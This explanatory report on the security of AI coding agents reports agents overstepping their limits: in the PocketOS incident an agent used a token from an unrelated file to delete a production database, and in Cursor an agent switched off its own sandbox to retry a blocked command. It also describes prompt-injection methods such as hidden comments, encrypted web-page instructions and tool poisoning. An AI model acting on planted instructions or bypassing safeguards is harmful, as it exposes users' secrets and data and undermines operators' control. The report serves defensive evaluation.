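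Supporters of waiting have a strong case for outside tests of what a vendor collects. One person with a laptop and a free proxy program found that xAI was collecting whole repositories, which its customers had little chance of learning from a contract. With the same tools, the payments company could run the test on its own account before giving an agent real code. It would need to repeat the test from time to time, since a vendor can use its own servers to change what an agent uploads without changing the version number.

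A strict network allowlist could have blocked ZCode's archives, which went to Alibaba Cloud. An allowlist that permitted Grok Build's requests to the model would also have permitted its repository bundles, because both went to the same internet address. Limiting what the agent can access is more reliable. The container described earlier would have kept both keys from either program, but it would not have protected the current source code.

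## Can outsiders' hidden instructions be stopped by testing and patching?

A harness that sends the vendor only what the task needs can still carry out a stranger's instructions. This is harder to test for than over-collection, because the attacker can keep rewriting the instructions until some version works.

### Why a model can be misled

A model receives the developer's request and everything else the agent reads as one stream of text. Vendors can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the developer's words more weight than the contents of a file, but that training only teaches a preference, which the right wording can overcome. Liu and colleagues call this a fault in the architecture and expect filters that look for suspicious wording to stay fragile until agents can separate instructions from data.

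The planted text need not look like malware. A polite sentence that presents a theft as a routine step before the real work may be enough. The text can sit in a web page, a file name or a tool's description. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, study attacks through tool descriptions, which they call tool poisoning. An agent reads a tool's description to learn how to use the tool, so instructions hidden there can take effect even if the tool's code is harmless. Some tools turn malicious only after the user has approved them.

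When the model follows a hidden instruction, the result depends on the harness and the limits around it. The same mistake that lets an attacker steal the live card key from the developer's laptop would give them only a test password in the container described earlier.

Removing one of an agent's tools may not stop these attacks. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed when the agent had no direct access to the terminal, because it could write the harmful command into source code that the developer would later run. The agents also adapted, so an attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's machine is organized. When a planted instruction told one agent to find cloud credentials, it first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory to save time.

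### Agents that read strangers' comments

Agents in the build pipeline are especially exposed, because strangers can often write to them and nobody watches each step. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacker wrote instructions in a proposed change's title, an issue report or a comment. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the agents leaked API keys through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server. A network allowlist that permitted GitHub would not have stopped the leak.

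Some projects were safer than the demonstrations suggest. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that, by default, GitHub withholds secrets from automated runs on changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a repository. But a workflow that responds to issue reports can still have access to secrets.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100 for the reports, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three companies published an advisory or requested an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, so customers on older versions had no warning. A buyer who judged these agents by their public record would have thought them safer than they were.

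Elad Meged of Novee Security then attacked the vendors' own repositories, which ran the vendors' default configurations and should be among the best-defended installations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. The harness made two decisions that would each have been reasonable alone: it approved a command because the command looked safe, then published the output by default.

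Google's and OpenAI's defences had different gaps. Meged attacked Gemini CLI in the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input, and the harness failed to enforce a restriction when the command ran. Google's advisory carries a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. Codex's sandbox protected a list of file paths, but in jobs with several stages, one stage could leave material that the next stage trusted. Underhill (2026), covering Novee's August presentation in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that one untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise a workflow.

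Meged reported several problems in Claude Code's default workflow, and Anthropic paid bounties over successive rounds. He says its fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", that the pipeline runs dozens of checks, and that each patch closed the hole he had reported. But he could tell from each patch where the boundary had moved and where to look next. In the final round, he recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed and that left no trace in the logs. He thinks paying for each bypass encourages a vendor to consider the matter closed when the underlying exposure remains.

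Novee builds agents that attack software, so it benefits if customers believe that agents must be constantly tested with attacks. But Anthropic's payments suggest that the findings were real.

### The web page that GitHub did not call a vulnerability

In October, the security firm Adversa AI got GitHub Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot, to leak a developer's secrets by asking it to read one web page. The agent was in autopilot mode, so it didn't stop to ask permission. Heaton explains that the page contained encrypted instructions, which safety filters could not recognise, and everything needed to decrypt them. The agent decrypted the instructions and followed them as if they were its own plan. The contents of a file of production passwords reached Adversa's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

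One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. At that rate, if the outcomes were independent, an attacker who got the first model to read three such pages would have about a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once. Adversa also says that users who leave model selection on automatic don't choose or see which model they get. Heaton sensibly advises them to pick a specific model.

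GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability (also reported by 三村, 2026, in *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証*). It told The Register that it declined because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

GitHub's reason has some merit, since the user had also switched on a mode that skips approvals, and no patch can determine which web pages are trustworthy. But a developer who asks an agent to read a library's documentation can't see hidden text in it, and reading unfamiliar pages is a large part of what agents are for. GitHub's reason also would not cover "Comment and Control", where a stranger brought the text to the agent. Given GitHub's answer, customers should not count on a patch. They have to decide for themselves which pages the agent may read and what it can reach while reading them.

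### Trust prompts and built-in browsers

Vendors have given a similar answer about harness flaws that involve a trust prompt, in which the user confirms that a project folder is safe. The security firm Wiz found one such flaw in six coding tools and named it GhostApproval. The flaw involves symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another file. The agent appeared to edit a harmless project file but changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, the reasoning of Claude Code's model identified a link's target as Claude's own settings file, but the approval prompt mentioned only project settings. Windsurf, another coding tool, wrote the change to disk before it showed the accept button, so the user could only undo the change.

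Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high-severity and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. However, it added a warning around the time Wiz published, and current versions of Claude Code check where a link leads. ITPro mentions no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The browsers built into coding tools have also had security flaws. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, but vendors loosened the restrictions in theirs so that agents could preview a project or read an open tab. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (29 October 2026) reported flaws that Forever Security had found in five products. In Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's editor VS Code, one click on a file in a rigged project could expose the rest of the disk, including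 login keys. In Copilot, a page could display a false web address. Neither problem is strictly prompt injection, because the page didn't have to mislead the model to do harm.

The flaw in Cursor did involve the model. A page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve by pressing Enter. The sandbox blocked the command at first, but it wasn't an enforced limit, because the agent could switch it off. The agent did so and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. Forever's command only opened a calculator, and the attack doesn't work every time or with every model.

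Cursor fixed its flaw within three weeks but never replied to the researchers. Copilot has a fix too, but Codex and VS Code still had none on 29 October, and OpenAI had not answered a report from July. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing the trust prompt. Anthropic declined the report it received on 23 July but accepted one, apparently about the same problem, that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. This suggests that whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who reads the report.

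Gal Weizman of Forever argues that the trust prompt protects nobody, because an agent is unusable in a folder until the user trusts it, so everyone clicks "Trust". He has research to promote, but Anthropic's own finding that users approve 97% of permission requests is consistent with his argument. The prompt may also appear too late. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious configuration file run code before the developer saw the trust prompt.

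### How often attacks succeed

These disclosures show that attacks can work, but most don't show how often. Other researchers have tried to measure that. Liu and colleagues' test of Cursor and Copilot covered 70 attack techniques and found similar success rates across programming languages. Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* summarises a study by researchers at the Israeli security firm Radware and the Technion, a university, who searched 145 million items on GitHub for real attack attempts. They found 2,281 issues, proposed changes and comments that contained hidden text addressed to AI. About two-thirds were notes that teams had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on other people's agents, most often to steal credentials, and the researchers replayed those against five models.

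| Test | Agents or models | What the testers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 314 instructions planted in rule files, across five codebases | 41% to 84% succeeded |
| Adversa, as told by Heaton | Copilot CLI in autopilot mode, with three models | One web page, tried repeatedly | One model complied half the time, two refused |
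| Radware and Technion, as told by Head Topics | Five models | 43 real attacks from GitHub | GPT-5.6 Luna complied with eight, the other four with none |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Claude Code with three Claude models, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 scenarios, ten times each | None succeeded against Claude Code, 5.83% against Codex |

The highest rates in the table come from the oldest products. Anthropic and Google have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor has reached at least version 3.0. The lower rates for newer products probably reflect some real progress, but the tests were not equally hard. Liu and colleagues planted their instructions in a file of coding rules. Agents are supposed to follow such files, so obeying one is less clearly a failure than obeying a stranger's web page. Also, many of the people behind the 43 real attacks probably had no chance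 to try them on these particular models first.

A company would pick a small, fast model like GPT-5.6 Luna to sort a large number of incoming issues, so the least trustworthy text may go to the cheapest model.

Anthropic's perfect score is consistent with Novee's success against Anthropic's pipeline, because Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of scenarios, while Meged studied each patch and adapted his attack to it. He also looked for gaps between approved steps, which a test of whether the model resists a planted instruction could easily miss. The Trajectory result is good evidence that Claude Code resists many attacks of the kinds tested, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who can try again after every fix.

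Huang and colleagues compared seven AI applications that connect to tool servers. They rated Claude Desktop and Claude Code at low to medium risk, Gemini CLI at medium, Cursor and Continue at medium to high, and Cline at high. Langflow, a visual builder for AI workflows, ranged from low to high. The ratings are based on existing studies and reports of flaws, so an application that more researchers have studied may look riskier. In their own experiments, they found that Claude Desktop had strong guardrails and Cursor was highly susceptible to several attacks, including one in which a poisoned tool changes how the agent uses another tool.

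Two of their criteria are somewhat questionable. They count human approval as a major protection, though they admit that tired users approve commands in batches. They based Claude Code's rating partly on developers seeing each command before it runs, but it now starts in auto mode, which skips most approvals. They also treat known flaws that the vendor has patched as a sign of medium risk, which assumes that patches work.

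Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*. They tested whether a planted file of project guidance could make agents write insecure code. Mild and forceful versions of the file presented safety checks as bad engineering. The researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two other models, on 36 programming tasks with and without the file. With the file, the share of secure solutions ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, with no consistent direction.

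Chance could explain changes of that size, so the files may have had no effect. But the researchers ran each task only once in each condition and could have detected only a large effect. They also measured code quality, not the theft of secrets, so their result can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' percentages.

They also found that spotting the attack didn't reliably protect the code. In 18 sessions, the model identified the file as an attack in its reasoning. Compared with the same tasks without the file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of those sessions and from insecure to secure in two. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode hardly ever did, even when it had recognized the attack in its reasoning.

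### Ordinary bugs or a flaw in the design

One argument for treating these flaws as ordinary bugs is that many are old mistakes. Programmers have known about symbolic links for decades, and they know how to enforce a restriction that a program has failed to apply. Vendors often fixed such flaws within weeks of hearing about them. Outsiders also find serious flaws in web browsers and operating systems every year, and companies keep using the software and install the updates.

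The opposing view is that the flaws share a cause that patches don't fix, and Cursor's history seems to support this. Liu and colleagues list flaws in how Cursor connected to tool servers (version 1.7 and earlier) and handled web pages (before version 2.0), and another that let some commands past its list of permitted commands (before version 2.3). Cursor fixed the GhostApproval flaw in version 3.0 and the browser flaw on 1 October. In each case, an attacker could use text or files from outside to trigger actions on the developer's machine.

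A list like this is weaker evidence against patching than it looks. More researchers now attack these products, and vendors keep adding features, such as browsers, that have their own bugs. As Cursor grew, the same list would appear even if every patch worked.

Novee's results are harder to explain that way, because Meged kept attacking the same pipeline and finding the same sort of mistake in new places. Anthropic used layers of checks, Google used several modes of execution and OpenAI used a sandbox, but all three failed where one stage relied on another stage's result that something was safe. Meged takes this as a sign of an assumption shared across the industry.

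The answer is probably different for the model and the harness. A harness is conventional software, and Meged describes a more fundamental repair than patching individual bypasses. The harness would recheck whether something is safe when it is used, instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage. He says some vendors have already made meaningful improvements. Nobody has shown an equivalent repair for the model, and training only reduces how often models follow outsiders' instructions.

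Patches remove flaws, and a patched agent is safer than an unpatched one. But as long as the model can be misled, each new feature may create another way for that mistake to cause real damage. The evidence so far suggests that AI coding agents as a class have this weakness, though it relies heavily on one researcher's account of one vendor's pipeline.

### A test that would settle it, and the consequences for waiting

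A better test would follow one agent through several releases. Outside teams would know how its defences worked, read every patch and get the same amount of time to steal a planted secret from each release. They would record separately whether the model followed the hidden instruction and whether the harness then let the secret out. If the teams broke the first few releases but failed on the next several, that would mean the flaws were ordinary bugs and the vendor had few left to fix. If they found a new route each time with about the same effort, that would mean the patches were closing individual routes without making the agent harder to attack.

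Novee's rounds with Anthropic come close to this, but they involved only one team, and Meged has not said how long each round took. He says his attacks became harder to detect, but that doesn't show they became harder to devise.

If the flaws are ordinary bugs, waiting for an outside test is reasonable and need not take long. The payments company could withhold sensitive access until testers had searched the agent thoroughly and the vendor had fixed what they found. After that, it would install updates promptly and keep new features off for a few months.

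If the weakness lies in the design, there may be no patch for it. A clean test result would show that the agent resisted the attacks the testers tried, but the next attacker would try others. Vendors' assurances would lose just as much value, since bug bounties and system cards also record attacks that someone has already thought of. A company that insisted on immunity would have to wait for a different kind of model. To use agents before then, it would have to rely on limiting what a misled agent can reach.

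The payments company can act without knowing which view is right. An agent that reads customers' bug reports should have no live keys and no way to publish what it finds, however well it scores on tests. Tests still help in choosing between products, because a model that leaks secrets in half of attempted attacks is a bad choice even inside a container.

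## Do agents' own mistakes exceed what people and review already let through?

Agents can also leak secrets and destroy data without outside interference. Developers did both long before agents existed, so it is more useful to compare agents' mistakes with the human mistakes that already get past approval prompts and code review. On the evidence so far, changes made with an agent's help leak secrets more often than other changes, but it is much less clear that agents cause the difference.

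### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Railway agree on the command that the agent ran, but not on why it could do so much damage.

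The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it came across credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage attached to a service on Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

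The agent then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` instruction with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

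On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway did recover the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. He says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. So the permanent loss was far smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his post, although his customers had already lost at least a day's normal business.

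### The agent's error and the access behind it

The agent's error was to delete a volume without checking what it held. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the action, so this may not be the confession Crane calls it. The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about Git commands, and this was not one. Crane's argument that written instructions to a model should never be the only safeguard is stronger.

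A tired developer could have made the same wrong guess about staging. The guess would have done little harm if the token had worked only in staging, because Railway would have rejected a command that affected production. Railway's web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, so an agent that repeated the command today would cause an outage instead of an apparent loss of three months' records.

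Crane says every Railway token had full powers and nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says customers could already create tokens limited to one project or environment, but he admits that the process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both have a reputation to protect, but on either account PocketOS was storing a token without knowing what it could delete, which was dangerous even before an agent read the file.

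Still, a developer with a login problem in staging probably would not have searched unrelated files for a token and tried it on the hosting company's API, as the agent did. Abdelwahab also argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make things worse. This is plausible, but he gives no figures, and Railway benefits from stressing how unusual agents are.

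Crane lists other accidents with Cursor, including one in which the agent kept running commands after the user had told it not to run anything. The list can't show how often agents make destructive mistakes, or whether they make more than people do, because nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong or the databases that people deleted by hand in the same months. The PocketOS case is good evidence of how much damage one mistake can do when the agent can reach a powerful token.

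### Secrets saved by "don't ask again"

Mistakes with secrets are easier to count because many of them become public. In November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported that Claude Code had been saving passwords and keys in a settings file that developers then published by accident.

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then records the permission as a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. Some rules cover a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm test`, but others contain the exact command, including any password in it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives the example of a `curl` command that contains a dummy access token. If the payments company's developer let the agent check a refund with a command that contained the live card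 key, and chose not to be asked again, the key would be in the file as plain text.

Claude Code tries to keep the file private by telling Git to ignore it, but it puts that instruction in the developer's personal Git settings rather than in the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that the instruction therefore does not apply when someone copies the project to another machine. It also fails if a folder becomes a repository later or if someone has already committed the file.

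Press reports give several different totals, partly because researchers searched different places.

| Who counted | What they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, current files | 104,185 copies of the settings file on public GitHub | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Apiiro, wider search | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |
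| GitGuardian | Settings files that people pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 credentials in 23,276 repositories |
| Lakera | About 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code | Live credentials in 33 of 428 settings files |

iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports Apiiro's figures, Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports GitGuardian's, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports Lakera's.

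Some reports say that Apiiro found secrets in 1,105 repositories. That figure almost certainly refers to the repositories with the 1,122 current files, since a few repositories could hold more than one such file. The larger figure of 1,994 comes from the wider search. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the current files, but the correct number is 1,379. Adding the 1,160 secrets found elsewhere brings the total to 2,539.

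Only about 1% of the current files held a secret, but some were serious, including 379 database passwords, a software agency's live token for the payment service Square, and the owner's password for a medical records database. Apiiro did not test whether these secrets worked, but GitGuardian tested the ones it found, and about one in six worked when it detected them.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands and that the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". He also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, because Claude Code makes Git ignore any such file it creates.

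The evidence is mostly against his last point. In all of the about 3,000 instances GitGuardian examined, the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories, Claude also co-authored a commit that changed the file. These findings make hand-written files an unlikely explanation for most of the leaks. They don't prove that the agent chose to publish the file, since a developer may have asked it to commit everything.

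Cherny recommended switching to auto mode, which skips most approval prompts, but he agreed with a reader that it could expose secrets in the same way. GitGuardian's monthly count of leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, perhaps because developers now see fewer prompts, though GitGuardian says it does not know why.

These leaks are hard to attribute to either the developer or the agent. The agent proposed a command containing a password, the developer approved it, the harness saved it in a file few people would think to check, and then the developer or the agent committed that file. Any study that divides leaks between people and agents has to decide how to classify such cases.

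### Two measures of leaked secrets

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of the public commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but its comparison is direct and covers a very large number of commits.

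A University of Texas at San Antonio study of agents' pull requests attributed 67.6% of the genuine secrets in them to humans. This seems to suggest that people's mistakes exceed agents' own.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. GitGuardian measured how often a commit contains a secret, whoever put it there. The San Antonio researchers looked only at secrets in agents' pull requests and identified who was responsible for each one. If 32 of every 1,000 commits made with Claude Code leak one secret each, and people are responsible for 67.6% of those secrets, then people would account for about 22 leaks and the agent for about 10. The baseline is 15 leaks per 1,000 commits, so commits made with the agent would leak about twice as often, even though the agent itself caused fewer than 15 leaks. The two studies covered different code, so this calculation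 only shows that both could be right.

GitGuardian's comparison does not show that Claude Code caused the higher rate either. People who use it may be less experienced, or may work more often on new projects that need keys for AI services. GitGuardian counted 81% more leaked secrets tied to such services in 2025 than the year before. Commits made with an agent may also be larger, which would make each one more likely to contain a secret even if the rate per line of code were the same. But the baseline includes Claude Code's commits, so the gap with purely human work is probably a little wider than reported.

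People were leaking many secrets before agents became common. GitGuardian found about 11 million in public commits in 2021, 21 million in 2024 and 28.65 million in 2025. The 31,088 credentials it counted from Claude Code's settings files over nearly two years equal only about a thousandth of the 2025 total. Fixing that fault would barely change the overall number, but it would matter a good deal to the medical records company.

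### Flaws in the code that agents write

Leaked secrets are only one kind of mistake. In March 2026, DryRun Security found at least one security flaw in 26 of 30 pull requests written by coding agents. That is a good reason to review agents' code carefully, but it doesn't show that their code is worse than people's, because DryRun had no control group of human developers doing the same work. DryRun also sells software that checks code for security flaws, so alarming results help its business.

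He and colleagues offer a better comparison and found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. But a missing check on who may issue a refund could remain in the code for years before anyone exploited it, so a steady reversal rate is weak evidence that security flaws did not increase. To find out whether agents write less secure code than people, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who wrote them.

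### What approval prompts and reviewers catch

Even if agents make no more mistakes than people do, a company needs to know how many of the agents' mistakes its checks would stop. Anthropic found that users approve the great majority of prompts, but this doesn't show how many of the approved commands were harmful. The leaked settings files are more informative, because their rules record commands that somebody approved with the password included. Many of those developers probably meant to run the command but didn't know that the harness would save it, and the approval prompt couldn't protect them from that without mentioning it.

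Apiiro recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands, which keeps passwords out of the settings file but can give the agent far too much freedom. UpGuard, a security company, found that 21.3% of the Claude Code settings files it examined allowed the agent to run any `curl` command without asking. A `curl` command deleted PocketOS's database, and a developer using Claude Code with that rule would have approved that kind of request in advance. A safer pattern would have to specify the address as well as the program.

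Reviewers also missed 81.1% of the secrets in the San Antonio study. The study covered only agents' pull requests, so it doesn't show whether reviewers do better with code written by people. They may well do no better, since a password in a long change is easy to overlook whoever wrote it.

Automated scanners did better, though on different material. Apiiro ran two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on 1,122 files known to contain secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643. Together they caught 907, or 81%, so it is worth running both. They mostly look for the standard formats of companies' keys, so they can miss an ordinary password typed into a command. These files had already passed whatever checks their owners used, so scanners would probably catch a larger share of the secrets that developers are about to commit.

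A rule that doesn't depend on recognising the secret is more reliable. The code host GitLab suggests rejecting any attempt to add `.claude/settings.local.json` to a repository, whatever the file contains. The rule does not stop changes to existing copies, so a company has to remove those first. The company should also replace any secret the file has ever held, because deleting the file leaves the secret in the Git history and in other people's copies. GitGuardian found the same access token in 559 versions of a single packaged program.

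None of these checks would have helped PocketOS, because reviewers and scanners examine changes to a repository, and the agent deleted the database without changing any code. Code review does not protect a company against commands that an agent runs directly on live systems.

### Rate, speed or reach

Agents could increase the harm from mistakes by making more of them for the same amount of work, by working too fast for people to keep up, or by having access to things that a person doing the same task would never touch. How much an organisation would gain by waiting for an outside test depends on which of these matters most.

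The evidence that agents make mistakes at a higher rate is moderate for leaked secrets and weak for flawed code. There is better evidence, from several studies, that developers produce more with agents, and the two effects multiply. Suppose the payments company's developers make 100 commits a month and leak secrets at GitGuardian's baseline rate, so that 1.5 of those commits contain a secret on average. If agents doubled the number of commits and each was as risky as the Claude Code commits in GitGuardian's data, the average would rise to 6.4. Reviewers who missed 81.1% of secrets would then let through about five a month, compared with about one before, and the company would notice only the higher output.

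An outside tester could measure how often agents and people make mistakes by giving them the same work. The tester could also easily measure how fast agents work, but couldn't tell whether a particular company has enough reviewers to keep up.

The main problem at PocketOS was how much the agent could access, which depends largely on the customer. A laboratory tester of Cursor would not have had PocketOS's token, but could have left a different powerful token in an unrelated file and recorded whether the agent used it. That would have revealed the habit that led to the deletion, though not how much damage it would do to any particular customer.

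The settings file problem was a fault in the tool itself, and outsiders found it without Anthropic's help. Apiiro got the same behaviour with two of Anthropic's latest models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that the harness was the cause. Users had been reporting the problem on GitHub since August 2025, and Lakera had found leaked credentials in April 2026. In November, Anthropic was still looking into what it could do. This supports the claim that outside testing finds faults buyers would miss, but it counts against the idea that vendors fix faults once outsiders have found them.

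A buyer who had read those early reports could have blocked the file more than a year before Apiiro published. The payments company also doesn't need a tester to deal with much of the problem of reach. It could list every token on its developers' machines, look up what each one can delete, and replace any that has more permissions than it needs.

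## What an independent check should test and how long its result holds

The payments company can list its own tokens without help, but someone has to run the agent and watch it to find out what it sends, whose instructions it follows and what it does with a token it comes across. The test described here has seven steps, most of which outsiders have already tried on at least one agent. The tester works on a disposable virtual machine with invented code and fake secrets, and writes down each pass condition before starting, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards.

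### Recording what is under test

The tester first records the version number, operating system, account type, model, all settings and the program's file hash. A file hash is a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes. cereblab published the hash of the Grok Build program, so anyone can check whether they have the same file.

The account type can change the result. One of cereblab's runs on a free account hit the usage limit before the program uploaded the repository's contents. The tester recovered a complete copy only after upgrading the account.

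The agent passes this step if an outsider could reproduce the setup from the record. A hosted agent fails if its vendor doesn't disclose the version, because nobody could tell whether a later test covered the same product.

### Capturing everything that leaves the machine

Next, the tester plants a different canary in each of five files: one the task requires, one it doesn't, one Git ignores, one deleted in an earlier commit, and one outside the project folder. Some canaries should look like real keys. Those in cereblab's tests did not, so the tests don't show whether Grok Build removes keys in a format it recognises.

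The virtual machine should allow outbound traffic only through the tester's proxy, and should block direct name lookups. Watching a single process is not enough, as cereblab's retracted first conclusion showed. A log on the machine helps identify the program behind each connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents, explains that analysing encrypted traffic gives only a probable answer and can't link the traffic to a process or user. Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, records new processes and connections and can record which process made each name lookup.

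The tester should try both a small and a large repository. cereblab saw Grok Build upload a 64 MB repository in one request, a 600 MB one in dozens of pieces, and parts of a 3 GB one directly to Google's storage servers. A test with only the small repository would have missed the direct uploads.

Programs often compress what they send, so the tester has to unpack every archive before searching it for canaries. The tester should also check that the canary from the file the agent read turns up. If it doesn't, the capture isn't working, and the absence of the other canaries doesn't show that their files weren't sent.

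The agent passes if the only canaries in the traffic come from files the task required and the tester can explain every destination, including companies other than the vendor. cereblab, for example, also recorded requests from Grok Build to Mixpanel, an analytics firm. If the tester can't decrypt some of the traffic, the agent has not passed. ZCode encrypted its archives before sending them, so a search would not have found a canary inside one.

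A canary also wouldn't reveal a small disclosure like Claude Code's altered apostrophe. To look for such disclosures, the tester can run the same task twice with one thing changed, such as the time zone or the gateway, and compare the two prompts character by character.

### Privacy settings and denied files

The tester then repeats the capture with different privacy settings but the same repository and request. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to test only the defaults, each setting changed alone, and the strictest combination. The agent passes if each setting does what an ordinary user would expect from its label and if, under the strictest combination, the agent sends only what the model needs. A training opt-out can pass without reducing the traffic, as long as the vendor doesn't imply that it will.

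Many agents also let users deny access to particular files. The tester denies access to a file with a canary in it, then asks for the contents by every route: the agent's file tool, a shell command, a search, a script that the agent writes and runs, a tool server, and the Git history. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried other routes on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. They used a relative path that leads out of the permitted folder, the full path of a file elsewhere on the disk, and a symbolic link. On average, OpenClaw resisted only 17% of these attempts.

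The agent passes only if the canary does not appear in the prompt, a session archive, a crash report or the transcript on the laptop. The model's refusal to reveal the file is not enough, because the harness may already have read the file and sent it to the vendor.

### Hidden instructions and every model the tool may use

To measure resistance to prompt injection, the tester hides instructions in text that strangers can write, such as a bug report or a library's release notes, and checks whether the agent leaks a fake key. The test has to cover every model the tool may select, since users of a tool like Copilot may not know which one they are using. Shan and colleagues ran the same 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models, and the agent resisted between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model.

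Testers should record how the model responded, not only whether it obeyed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), the original account of the 43 real attacks from GitHub, reports that Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus never obeyed, but that Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of the 43 runs and Opus in 22. An empty answer is weaker evidence of resistance than a finished task with a warning about the hidden text, which Sonnet produced in 24 runs. The researchers used simulated tools and took only one response per attack, so they rightly don't claim that their results predict how often such attacks succeed in practice.

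The tester must also decide what counts as a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. That rule makes sense for studying hidden attacks, but a test for buyers should count every leak, because the payments company would lose its key whether or not the agent mentioned it.

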